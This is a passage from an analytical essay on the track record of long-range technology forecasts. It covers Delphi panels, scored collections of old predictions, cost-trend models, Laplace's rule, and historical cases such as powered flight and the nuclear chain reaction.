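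Asking the experts again sometimes improved their forecasts. Their median date for wide and socially accepted use of drugs that change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Prozac went on sale in the United States in 1988, so if antidepressants count, the last date was the closest. But the researchers had changed the wording between rounds, so the forecasts may have improved because the question was clearer rather than because the experts learned from one another.

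The panels' membership changed as well. Only 15% of the automation panel's participants answered all four questionnaires, and 42% answered just one, so some of the apparent convergence may have come from changes in who answered. Gordon and Helmer admitted this and said they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons.

### Sackman's criticism and the replies

The strongest attack on the method came from RAND itself. In *Delphi Assessment*, a study for the US Air Force, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it. He argued that researchers chose their "experts" unsystematically, asked vague questions and accepted snap judgements on complex issues. He also cited evidence that experts and laymen often gave indistinguishable answers. He called the agreement that emerged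 over several rounds "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

The IQ item fits that last complaint fairly well, although it cannot show whether the experts gave in to the group or were persuaded by it. The more rigorous questionnaires Sackman proposed instead would have dealt with the vague wording and the changing panels, but they would not have shown in 1964 whether a forecast for 1990 was correct. He also acknowledged that he had not compared Delphi with other forecasting methods, so his study does not show that a planner would have done better with one of them.

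Gordon and Helmer had anticipated some of this criticism in 1964. They did not claim that their predictions were reliable, and argued that most of the objections applied even more strongly to less systematic ways of using expert judgement. That is a reasonable defence of asking experts carefully, but not of trusting the dates they give. Gordon later conceded more, writing that Delphi panels are too small to produce statistically significant results and represent only their own members' opinions, and that the method's value is in the ideas and arguments it brings out. If so, the panel's reasons for expecting fusion mattered more than the 1986 date.

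Some experimental evidence also favoured Delphi. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, gave 40 short-range prediction questions to eight groups of about 20 students and graduates, and could later check 32 of the answers. Delphi worked at least as well on these as it had on factual questions. This partly meets Sackman's demand for outside checks, but students' predictions about the near future are a poor guide to how well physicists will predict the date of a fusion reactor.

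Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, ran a closer test by going back to people who had taken part in a 1969 Delphi forecast. About eight years later, they judged their forecasts too optimistic, and many had lost faith in the whole project. The later *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* notes that researchers have carried out few validation studies of Delphi and often fail to describe the conditions in which they used it.

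## What large collections of old forecasts show

Five famous cases are too few to show how reliable technology forecasts usually are. Since 2002 several researchers have scored large collections of old forecasts and found success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from their different definitions of success.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In a 2002 study, Richard Albright had eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that about 45% earned an average rating of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate. The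 judges gave some of their best ratings to business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half of those in other fields. Albright's explanation was that computers and communications had been getting steadily better and cheaper before 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Human hibernation had no such trend, because nobody had managed it even briefly.

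Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They added a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each item on the main list more than 83%. He is reading a loose phrase exactly, but even a much lower figure would be well above 45%.

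### Two studies that checked the dates

In a 2013 study, Fye and a team that included Mullins used the 30% rule to score about 300 technology forecasts. They measured how far out each date was, which Albright's judges had not done. According to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones.

Mullins's 2018 study covered forecasts at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Her team extracted 769 forecasts and could check 435, of which 152, or 35%, succeeded. This time the success rate did not fall with distance, at 34% for ten-year forecasts and 36% for those of more than 20 years. But the 30% rule allows larger errors in years for longer forecasts, so the errors may still have grown with distance. Only 128 of the 435 forecasts were about technology, and many of the others were about population or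 the economy.

The method of forecasting mattered more:

| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Mullins concluded that trend analysis is more accurate than expert opinion, but the two methods weren't tested on the same questions. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from the 1964 RAND survey, in which experts had to guess such things as when fusion power would arrive. Half of the quantitative trend forecasts came from a United Nations study of urban and rural population, which extended census figures. The experts might have forecast population just as accurately, and trend analysis can't be used on a technology with nothing to measure.

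Her conclusion that every method beats an uninformed guess is too strong as well. She tested whether each method did significantly worse than guessing, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. After she removed outliers, the expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time. That is not significantly worse than guessing, but it is no evidence that experts do better.

Mullins also found that events came early about as often as they came late. This covers only events that happened, and it leaves out twelve forecasts with errors of more than 23 years. In the expert forecasts, only 19 of the 58 events had occurred. Those 19 came six years earlier than forecast on average, which makes the experts look cautious, but the average excludes the other 39 events, including fusion power.

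### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of which was a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world and gave partial credit to forecasts that were partly right. A technology counted as existing if it had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally.

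The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communications, computing and electronic warfare scored 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. Albright found the same pattern, although Kott and Perconti think the reasons for it are far from obvious.

The high average does not mean that military forecasters are five times as good as the ones who scored 14%. Kott and Perconti treated 2020 as a deadline, so a technology that arrived in 2001 counted as a full success. Some technologies already existed when they were forecast. One 1996 forecast was that cruise missiles would be stealthy, but the US Air Force had had a stealthy cruise missile since the early 1990s. Kott and Perconti also dropped vague statements and removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made". They acknowledge that they did not count important technologies the forecasters had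 missed.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright, 2002 | 100 | Good average rating from judges | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, 2013 | about 300 | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins, 2018 | 435 | The same, or within a stated range | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti, 2018 | 81 | Working system by 2020 | 0.76 on average |

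### Political forecasts over 25 years

None of those studies could test calibration properly, because the forecasters had rarely given probabilities. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, collected probabilities, but about politics. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last 25-year forecast period ended in 2022.

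Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, found that specialists beat generalists on questions about nuclear weapons but not on those about borders. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures accuracy as the chance that a forecaster rated an event that happened as more likely than one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. On the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89.

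These scores are high for forecasts made 25 years ahead, but they measure resolution, not calibration. A forecaster who gave Pakistan a 20% chance of testing a nuclear bomb and Ireland a 10% chance would have ranked them correctly but overstated Ireland's chance. The questions may also have been easy, since anyone who followed the news knew that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to test a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the samples were small, the probability scale was flawed and the forecasters had little time to think.

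They also discuss a mistake that could affect technology forecasts. If an event has a constant 5% chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

Many people give almost the same probability for the next five years as for the next 25, and others add up the yearly risks. Someone who makes either mistake may be calibrated about the shorter period but badly wrong about the longer one.

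The nuclear questions differ from most of the cases in this history because the technology already existed. Five countries had openly built nuclear weapons by 1988, and experts could study how they had done it. The high scores therefore show that some long-range forecasting is possible, but not that experts can predict inventions.

### Why old records teach so little

Muehlhauser hoped to learn from this kind of evidence how far to trust long-range forecasts, but mostly gave up, partly because of vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was for a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It may be right if "wide access" means thousands of users, but it came true decades late if it means billions. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but Mullins's team could not find exact figures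 for that year.

We also don't know how difficult the questions were. Nobody asked ordinary educated people in 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, so we have no baseline for judging whether a 45% success rate is impressive or dismal. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters had little reason to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies later checked the forecasts.

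I think the missing baseline is the most serious of these problems, because it's very hard to reconstruct what informed people would have said in 1967 about a question nobody asked them. By contrast, careful judges can settle on a reasonable reading of vague wording, and a date without a probability can serve as a rough median.

### Three science-fiction writers

Karnofsky is more optimistic in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. In 2022 he commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they were famous for their fiction rather than for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

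| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, ignoring the ambiguous | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record is impressive because many of his predictions were detailed and far from obvious. In 1964, a year after Clarke told the BBC that people would land on Mars by 1988, Asimov wrote that only uncrewed ships would have landed there by 2014. Karnofsky argues that past forecasters were often overconfident but still made interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He concludes that people should take careful forecasts about AI seriously, since much more effort has gone into them than into the three novelists' predictions.

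The programmer Dan Luu thinks this reading is too generous. Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which Luu would count as misses. The table's last column is stricter than Luu proposes. It counts every ambiguous case as a failure, which lowers the rates by 3 to 9 percentage points. Luu's more damaging objection is that Arb marked some passages right whose wording hardly made them predictions, including a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sport. Luu also reviewed well-known futurists himself, using stricter rules, and found that none of those with enough clear predictions to score got more than about 10% right.

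Luu is right that the success rate of vague predictions is a poor guide to how precise ones will fare. But nobody knows how hard the predictions were, which weakens both his low figures and Karnofsky's higher ones. Most of the novelists' predictions also had no clear date, so Arb assigned them an average horizon. The exercise therefore gives some evidence that thoughtful people can guess what will be invented, but very little about whether they can guess when.

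### Forecasting costs from a trend

The evidence is much better for technologies already in production, because people have recorded their costs for years. Trend extrapolation extends these cost trends into the future. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how wrong such extrapolations are likely to be.

They started from a general version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. They worked with the logarithm of the cost, which turns a constant percentage fall into a straight line. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the trend, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage of materials raises the cost this year, the forecast for every later year starts from the higher level.

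A forecaster who extends the trend can be wrong for two reasons. New shocks will occur, and the forecaster has only estimated the trend from a limited number of past years. If shocks are independent, the expected squared error is about

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from the new shocks and the second from the uncertain trend.

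Suppose a forecaster has five past changes. One year ahead, the brackets contain 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Twenty years ahead, they contain 20 + 80 = 100, and the 80 comes from not knowing the trend precisely. The typical error is the square root of the total, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. With 16 past changes, the total at twenty years would be only 45.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they pretended to be in some past year, estimated the trend from the previous five changes in cost, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this for every year they could gave 6,391 forecasts. They then divided each error by the size the formula predicted. If the formula was right, the scaled errors for all 53 technologies should follow the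 same bell-shaped curve.

The simple formula understated the squared errors by a factor of about two, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, the errors fitted the curve well, although progress at long horizons was slightly slower than predicted. The model's probabilities were close to calibrated by this test.

The forecast for solar panel prices shows how wide a realistic range can be. A panel cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and its price had been falling by about 10% a year. Extending that trend gives about $0.15 in 2030, in 2013 dollars. The formula gives a two-thirds chance of a 2030 price between about $0.05 and $0.42, and a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024, panels were selling for around $0.10 per watt, well below the central forecast for 2030 but within the two-thirds range.

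The test has two weaknesses. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the allowance for runs of good and bad years to fit the same errors they were trying to explain. They also used the full cost history to decide which technologies were improving, and dropped 13 that were not, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1960s would not have known to leave it out, so the model's calibration applies to technologies that do keep getting cheaper.

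### Experts against models

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked expert and model forecasts from various past years against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Some models used Moore's law, in which costs fall with time, and others used Wright's law, in which costs fall as total production grows. The models' central forecasts were closer to the real costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained those costs more often.

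Both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost every technology. The experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030, which suggests that the experts were overconfident, given their record for 2019. This comparison is fairer than Mullins's because the experts and the models forecast the same technologies.

But the models need data, and for a technology with no cost data yet, expert judgement is often the only source, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the work by the research institute CMCC. Data from the first few years may not be enough either. *The structure of technological learning* shows that forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, can differ widely even with the same assumed rate of learning, depending on whether makers of different designs in different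 countries learn from one another.

One possible compromise is to ask experts about a technology's design, which they can judge better than its future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much engineers must customise it for each site. Analysts then look up how fast costs have fallen for other technologies with similar ratings. The projected ranges overlapped well with the real costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. This is encouraging, but all three were already in production. A fusion plant would be a harder test because nobody knows its final design.

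### A direct test of whether prototypes help

None of these studies recorded whether anyone had built a prototype when the forecast was made. Mullins coded six attributes of each forecast, such as its method, subject and horizon, but not the state of the technology. Arb came closest by rating the difficulty of each prediction from 1 to 5. A 5 meant "prescient, no trend to go off", and a 4 meant the prediction was above the trend or oddly detailed.

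By Karnofsky's figures, excluding ambiguous cases, the three writers were right on 25 of 62 predictions rated 4 or 5 (40%) and 146 of the other 327 (45%). The difference is small, which is surprising if forecasters need a trend to work from. But the comparison is rough, because a prediction can be above the trend for a technology that already exists, and the raters knew which predictions had come true.

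A better test could start from the spreadsheets of forecasts that Mullins published. For each technology forecast, two people would independently record how developed the technology was when the forecast was made, from a feasibility argument alone to a product in use. They would use only publications of the time and would not see the outcome or the date the forecast predicted. They would also record whether there was a measured trend, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a prototype helps forecasters in itself or only by giving them something to measure.

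The next step would be to compare the groups' success rates and median timing errors, counting technologies that have still not arrived. The forecasts should have similar horizons and, if possible, come from the same document, such as the 1964 survey.

Detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 40% would take about 80 forecasts in each group. Mullins's 128 technology forecasts are slightly too few, even if they divide evenly between the groups, but adding the 300 from the earlier study might be enough. More than 80 per group would be better, since forecasts by the same people tend to be wrong together.

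Language models could make finding more forecasts less work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used one to extract Asimov's predictions from a newspaper article. It found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had found and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. The trial was tiny and used models that are now out of date. Newer models would probably do better, but their training data also includes how the technologies turned out, so they are better suited to finding forecasts than to judging without hindsight what existed at the time.

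Even a large re-analysis would mostly measure accuracy, not calibration, because the old forecasters didn't give probabilities. It could test whether about half the technologies arrived by their forecast dates, both among those with a prototype and among those without one. Testing calibration at other probabilities would require new forecasts that include probabilities, and a wait of several decades.

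## Is a partial solution needed for calibrated forecasts?

Nobody has run that re-analysis yet, so the best available comparison is between the five famous cases. The table shows the median error, in years, of the dated forecasts made before and after the first partial demonstration in each case.

| Technology | Target | First partial demonstration | Typical error before it | Typical error after it |
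|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed spaceflight | People in orbit and on the Moon | Sputnik 1, 1957 | −42 (3 forecasts) | −2.5 (5 forecasts) |
| Machine translation | Reliable translation without an editor | Georgetown-IBM, 1954 | No dated forecasts | +58 (4 forecasts) |
| Cancer cures | An end to cancer deaths | Farber's remissions, 1948 | No traceable dated forecasts | At least +11 and +50 (2 forecasts) |
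| Fusion power | A power station supplying a grid | Scylla, 1958 | At least +51 (1 forecast) | At least +28 (3 forecasts) |
| Quantum computing | Factoring a 2048-bit RSA key | Willow, 2024 | Too early to score | Too early to score |

Only spaceflight has several forecasts from both before and after a partial solution. Those forecasts improved a great deal after Sputnik. If the V-2 is the milestone instead, the later median is still −2.5, but only Stewart's 1930 forecast counts as earlier. The later forecasters were also closer to the event, however, which makes large errors less likely. The row leaves out Mars, where Clarke and the RAND panel were at least 26 years too early.

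The other rows are even weaker evidence. The fusion error shrank only because later forecasters named later years. (Bishop is missing because he wrote in the same year as the first demonstration.) In translation, three forecasts from 1954 and 1964 were more than 50 years too early, and one from 2016 was a year too late. We can't tell from these numbers whether forecasters need a partial solution, so we should look at the reasons for thinking they do.

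### The case that early dates are guesses

The argument goes like this:

1. A forecaster can give calibrated dates only by counting how long many similar technologies took, or by measuring something that is approaching a known finishing level.
2. Before a partial solution, there is nothing similar to count and nothing to measure.
3. Any date given before a partial solution is therefore a guess.

The conclusion follows if forecasters have nothing to count or measure. They usually have something, but it often doesn't help much.

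### Calibrated but uninformative

Forecasters can nearly always find a reference class if they define it broadly enough. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* uses the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. It lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. A forecaster can apply that figure to a technology that nobody has begun to build.

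The reference class is biased, though, as Davidson acknowledges, because all 11 examples succeeded. Nobody has a list of the technologies that scientists tried just as hard to build but never did. If there were 11 of those too, only five or six of the 22 technologies would have arrived within 75 years, and the chance of success by that point would fall from a half to a quarter.

Even a sound base rate assigns the same probability to every technology in the class, so a forecaster who relies on it alone is calibrated but, like the coin-tosser, has no resolution. Calibration therefore does not require a partial solution, but predicting which technologies will arrive first requires knowing something about each one.

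### Laplace's rule and the starting year

A forecaster who distrusts every reference class can still use the technology's own record of failure. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. To apply his answer to a technology, assume that the chance of success is the same every year but unknown, and that at the start every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After *n* years without success, the chance for next year is

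1/(*n* + 2)

The chance of failing in all of the next *m* years is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

because everything in between cancels. This equals one half when *m* is *n* + 1. So if people have been trying for *n* years, they have an even chance of succeeding in the next *n* + 1. Turchi's suggestion that the predicted wait for fusion has matched the age of the research is almost exactly Laplace's rule.

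The answer depends heavily on when the counting starts. Here is what the rule would have given for powered flight at the end of 1901:

| Count from | Years without success | Chance for 1902 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1500, Leonardo da Vinci's drawings | 401 | 0.2% | 2303 |
| 1799, George Cayley's design with fixed wings | 102 | 1% | 2004 |
| 1891, Otto Lilienthal's first glides | 10 | 8% | 1912 |
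| 1899, the Wright brothers' first research | 2 | 25% | 1904 |

A forecaster in 1901 had no good reason to start counting with the Wrights, two bicycle makers from Ohio. The last row looks very accurate in hindsight because they flew in December 1903. Assuming a constant chance favours a late start, because far more people were working on flight in the 1890s than in 1500, but it does not single out a year. Davidson found the same problem with human-level AI, where counting from 1800, 1956 or 2000 gives a chance of about 7%, 20% or 43% by 2036.

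Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that it starts out far too optimistic. It gives any project a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson instead sets a lower first-year chance of 1/*N*, which falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* years of failure. Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2. If *N* is 300, the chance of flight in 1902 is 1 in 701 counting from 1500 and 1 in 302 counting from 1899, so the starting year matters much less. But the choice of *N* matters a great deal. With *N* at 300, even for a forecaster who counts from 1899, the total chance of flight doesn't reach 50% until 2202.

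A forecaster who picks *N* has to state how hard the problem looked before anyone tried it. That gives the approach some use, though a commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls it useless, partly because nobody can say what a "first trial" is. But *N* is still a judgement, and failures change it slowly.

The unit of time causes trouble too. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. If each decade is one trial, the chance of a second quiet decade is 2/3. If each year is a trial, it is 11/21, or 52%. They recommend

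*T*/(*T* + *t*)

as the chance of no success in the next *t* years after *T* years without one, which is the same in any unit. It still depends on when *T* began. They also warn that it works badly when people have been trying only briefly at something likely to take a long time, which describes most unbuilt technologies.

### A finishing level without a device

Theory can establish how well a technology must perform to work, even before anyone has built it, as the rocket equation, the Lawson criterion and the threshold theorem all did. Sevilla and Riedel combined that kind of threshold with measured qubit counts and error rates to forecast a full range of dates four years before Google's Willow chip.

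The measurements require hardware, but hardware built for another purpose can be enough. In the early 1950s, for example, forecasters could have compared the speed of military missiles with the speed needed for orbit. So forecasters sometimes have something to measure before a partial solution exists.

Even without a partial solution, a calibrated forecast needs a correct estimate of the performance a working version requires. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but bad assumptions led him to conclude that a Moon rocket would have to weigh a million tons. Simon Newcomb, a better-known astronomer, made the same kind of mistake about flight.

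### Powered flight

In September 1901 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that flying machines get harder to build as they get bigger. Doubling a machine's length, width and thickness makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would come from a watchmaker and carry "nothing heavier than an insect". He thought inventors would need a new metal or a new force to build one that could carry a man.

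Newcomb's geometry was correct, but a designer does not have to enlarge every part equally. Lift also grows with the square of the speed, so a machine with twice the load on its wings can stay up by flying about 41% faster. Newcomb wanted a metal so light that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton, and so rigid that the sheet would be as stiff as a board. It would have to be slightly lighter than aluminium. The Wrights used cloth over wooden frames braced with struts and wires. Their 1903 machine had 47 square metres of wing and weighed about 340 kg with its pilot.

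Newcomb also relied on a reference class. He grouped flight with squaring the circle and other problems that people had studied for centuries without success, and argued that most of the great inventions of the nineteenth century were ones nobody had been looking for. Someone who compared flight with other engineering problems would have reached a different answer.

A partial demonstration already existed, though Newcomb's article does not mention it. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-powered model for about a kilometre. It weighed more than 10 kg, so the flight had already disproved the insect limit that Newcomb later proposed. But Langley also drew the wrong conclusion from the model. It had no pilot to control it, and a full-size version needed a much stronger structure. His full-size machine crashed into the Potomac River in October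 1903 and again in December.

Wilbur Wright was nearly as pessimistic as Newcomb in 1901, although he knew far more. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reproduces a 1908 speech in which Wright recalled telling his brother Orville that men would not fly for 50 years. If that means 1951, the temporal error is −48 years. The figure is not very reliable, because Wright was telling a self-deprecating story seven years later, and in another version he said a thousand years.

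By August 1901 the Wright brothers had a glider that had carried Wilbur more than 100 metres, but it produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. According to *The Beginning of Human Flight*, they decided the published tables of air pressure were worthless. They built a small wind tunnel and tested more than a hundred surfaces during the winter of 1901–02. Wilbur had made his pessimistic forecast just before he got reliable measurements. With those measurements the brothers could calculate how much wing they needed, and they flew two years later.

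Even with a working prototype, it was hard to predict when others would catch up. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright held to his prediction that an independent solution would take at least five years, and pointed out that three rivals in France had expected to surpass the brothers within three months. Two years after that forecast, the rivals had not done so. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909. But Chanute, an engineer who corresponded with the Wrights, had published drawings of their 1902 glider in France in 1903, so it is hard to say whether any rival's work was independent enough to test Wright's prediction.

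### The nuclear chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in splitting atoms "was talking moonshine". That wording comes from the report in *The Times*, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). The report in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), has "the merest moonshine".

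Rutherford was discussing machines that fire protons at atoms. The best machine described at the meeting accelerated protons through 700,000 volts. A proton that splits a lithium nucleus at that energy releases about 25 times the energy it arrived with, so at least one proton in 25 would have to split a nucleus to get the energy back. Fewer than one in a million did. Rutherford could compare the measured success rate with the rate needed to break even, and he is still right about protons.

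Rutherford seems to have meant more than that. A biography quotes him as believing that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford was deliberately discouraging the idea because he feared a terrible new weapon. If so, his public forecasts are poor evidence of what he believed. We can't tell from the speech whether Jenkin is right, but the *Nature* report shows that Rutherford expected great things of the neutron, the particle that later made atomic energy possible.

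Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read about the speech in a newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (1968), Szilard describes crossing a London street and thinking of an element whose atoms split when they absorb one neutron and emit two. Those two neutrons could split two more atoms and release four. After 80 rounds of doubling there would be more than 10²⁴ neutrons, about as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. This feasibility argument has an exact threshold, which is that on average at least one neutron from each split atom must split another.

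Szilard did not know which element would work. He suspected beryllium, because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong, and later investigated indium. On 21 December 1938 Szilard, the idea's strongest supporter, wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent on it because he could not make it work. Sixteen days later the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that neutrons split uranium, which partially demonstrated the idea.

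Early in 1939 Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist at Columbia University, whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Fermi called it a "remote possibility", meaning 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that a 10% chance was not remote if they might die from it.

Fermi's figure was probably too low. Uranium has about 1.6 neutrons for every proton, but stable nuclei half its size have only about 1.4, so the fragments had to have excess neutrons. They might have lost the excess without emitting free neutrons, though, and nobody knew how many free neutrons would be left to continue the reaction. One 10% forecast cannot show that Fermi was badly calibrated, and the only source for it is Szilard's memory some twenty years later.

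Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon. From then on, physicists could estimate how many neutrons from each fission would cause another fission, a number they called *k*. It was about 0.87 in Fermi's first large test in 1941. *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993) recounts that Fermi demonstrated the first self-sustaining reaction under a Chicago grandstand in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech. No fission power station supplied a grid until 1954.

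### Selected stories

People retell these two stories, like the one about the *New York Times* and Goddard's rocket, because of how things turned out. Hardly anyone quotes the two correct judgments Newcomb also made in his 1901 article. He argued that airships would be too bulky and meet too much air resistance to become ordinary transport for passengers and freight, and he dismissed a scheme, funded by Congress, to make rain in Texas with dynamite.

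Simon Newcomb's most famous line, that flight by heavier-than-air machines is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", has no known source, according to Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*. He did write that the case against a practical flying machine was as complete as a demonstration could be. He probably wrote this before the Wrights flew, although it appears in *Side-Lights on Astronomy*, a book published in 1906, three years after their flight. Newcomb explains in the book that he took the chapter from magazine articles published in 1901 and October 1903.

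The two stories therefore cannot show how often experts are too pessimistic. But Wright's remark, if he remembered it correctly, is a counterexample to the claims that inventors are always too optimistic about their own work and that a partial solution is enough to predict the date accurately. He had already flown a glider when he made the remark.

### Whether, when and who pays

*Futurism's Track Record*, an online discussion of old predictions, gives the impression that futurists have judged what is feasible far better than when it would arrive. The five cases broadly fit this pattern. Oberth was right that people could travel in space, and Weaver was right that machines could translate usefully, but neither could have given a reliable date.

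Part of this difference comes from how the forecasts are scored. A single success refutes someone who says a technology will never come, but no delay can refute someone who says it will come eventually. Seventy years of waiting for fusion power have not proved its believers wrong, and another seventy would not either. A record of being right about feasibility is therefore impressive only if it includes technologies that the forecaster correctly called impossible.

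A date also depends on money. Leaving aside success without proper funding, the chance that a technology arrives by a given year is

P(funding) × P(success by that year, given funding)

Suppose a forecaster in the 1960s thought a Mars programme had a 25% chance of being funded and, if funded, an 80% chance of landing people there by 1988, which makes the overall chance 20%. Another forecaster might be sure of the funding but give the engineers only a 20% chance of success. Both would publish the same number, but a successful test flight should raise the second forecast much more than the first, and a cut to NASA's budget should lower the first much more than the second.

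The 1976 fusion plan separated uncertainty about funding from uncertainty about the technology by giving a different date for each level of spending. But nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition is met, and Congress did not provide the money.

The amounts of money needed can be small. In 1934 Szilard thought that £2,000 would pay for a systematic test of all 92 elements, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise it for him but failed. Szilard's patent application had already named uranium as an element with enough energy to break apart. The money might have brought the discovery of fission forward by several years. But Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons that same year and did not realise that some of the atoms had split, so Szilard might have missed it too.

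### Which partial solutions help

A forecaster can be calibrated without a partial solution, because a good base rate is enough. But forecasting a date specific to one technology usually requires a partial solution, and many partial solutions don't help. The useful ones provide a quantity to measure and a known target level, with no unsolved problem between the current level and the target.

| Forecast | Measured quantity | Known threshold | Unsolved problem | Temporal error |
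|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954, translation | None | None | Choosing meanings in ordinary text | +64 |
| Clarke, 1963, Moon landing | Rocket speed and payload | Yes | None, mostly size and reliability | −1 |
| US plan, 1976, fusion | Density × confinement time | Yes | How a large plasma loses heat | at least +28 |
| NCI, 2003, no cancer deaths | Death rate | Yes, zero | Curing most cancers that have spread | at least +11 |
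| AI researchers, 2016, translation | Ratings of translations | Yes, an untrained bilingual | None, as it turned out | −1 |

The fusion and cancer plans failed even though both had a measured quantity and a threshold. Unlike the two successes, each had an unsolved problem, although the fusion plan was also underfunded. The unsolved-problem column is the hardest to fill in without hindsight. In 2016, for example, nobody could be certain that neural networks would keep improving until they matched a bilingual person.

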